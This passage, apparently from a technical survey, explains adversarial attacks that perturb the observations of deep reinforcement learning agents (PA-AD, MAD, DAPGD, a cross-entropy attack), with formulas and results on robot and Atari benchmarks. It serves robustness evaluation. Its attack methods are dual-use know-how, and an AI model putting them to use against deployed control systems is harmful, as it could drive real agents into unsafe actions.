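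The learned attacker reduced reward the most on every robot. Ant and HalfCheetah earned negative reward under it because they moved away from their goal, whereas Robust Sarsa mostly made them stop. The comparison somewhat favours the two strongest attacks, since Zhang and colleagues tried many settings for both and reported the lowest reward. But on Ant and HalfCheetah, the gaps between these attacks and MAD are too large to be fully explained by this.

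A learned attacker needs many practice episodes, and the problem becomes very hard if each perturbation is an entire image. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, made it smaller in PA-AD by learning only the direction in which to push the action distribution. They call the network that learns this direction the director, and the gradient search that then pushes as far as possible the actor. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so the director has far fewer numbers to choose than an attacker who must set every pixel. (The attack that appears as PA-AD in the *CIVA* results learns the perturbations directly and has no such division.)

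Sun and colleagues justify this design with a theorem for environments with finitely many states. Some of the action distributions an attacker can produce lie on the outer boundary, where the attacker cannot go any further from the clean distribution in the same direction. The theorem guarantees that at least one of the worst attacks produces only distributions on this boundary.

A perturbation that maximises the BD is always on the boundary too, because the BD keeps rising along any straight line away from the clean distribution. Pushing far is therefore correct, but DAPGD may push in the wrong direction. If there is a wall on the right, a director could learn to steer the car towards it, whereas DAPGD's random start may send the car left, as in the example with two sensor readings.

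### When there is no reliable value estimate

An attacker can also use a distance to move the agent towards a chosen bad policy. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack that first finds a deceptive policy that earns a low return. It then uses PGD to minimise the total variation distance between the agent's perturbed action distribution and that of the deceptive policy.

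The BD could serve the same purpose. If the deceptive policy always takes one action a*, the BC is √q(a*), and so

BD = −½ ln q(a*)

Minimising this distance makes the bad action as likely as possible. Finding the deceptive policy is harder and again requires knowledge of the rewards.

Without such knowledge, the agent's own probabilities may still contain some information about value. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, considers an ideal policy whose action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/m), where m is a positive number that may differ between states. An action's probability then reveals its value, and an attacker can minimise the expected value by maximising the cross-entropy

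−Σ q(a) ln p(a)

This loss moves probability towards actions that are unlikely under the clean policy. In the example with two equally good routes, the loss equals ln 2 for every q, so the attacker gains nothing by changing the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. The same change raises the BD to 0.112.

Wang tested the cross-entropy attack on three Atari games, averaging each result over 2,500 episodes. Undefended agents did so badly under every gradient attack that the attacks differed little in effect. Among agents with adversarial training, the cross-entropy attack led to clearly lower returns than the other attacks on SpaceInvaders, but there was little difference on Boxing. The method depends on how well the agent's probabilities reflect the true values, and a trained network's probabilities may reflect them only roughly.

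For a fixed-covariance policy, the cross-entropy is four times the BD plus a constant. Wang's attack and DAPGD would therefore take the same steps from the same random start. If the values fall as actions move away from the mean, as the ideal policy requires, DAPGD already pushes the agent towards worse actions without a critic or reward information.

The results on the four robots support using a distance when the only available value estimate is poor. MAD reduced reward more than the attack on the agent's own critic did on all four, though only slightly more on Hopper. Ant kept 87 per cent of its reward under the critic attack and 31 per cent under MAD. Both MAD and DAPGD need only the policy network and an observation to perturb, so an evaluator can compute the distances from recorded data. The evaluator still has to run the attacked agent and measure its return to find out how much reward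 the agent loses.
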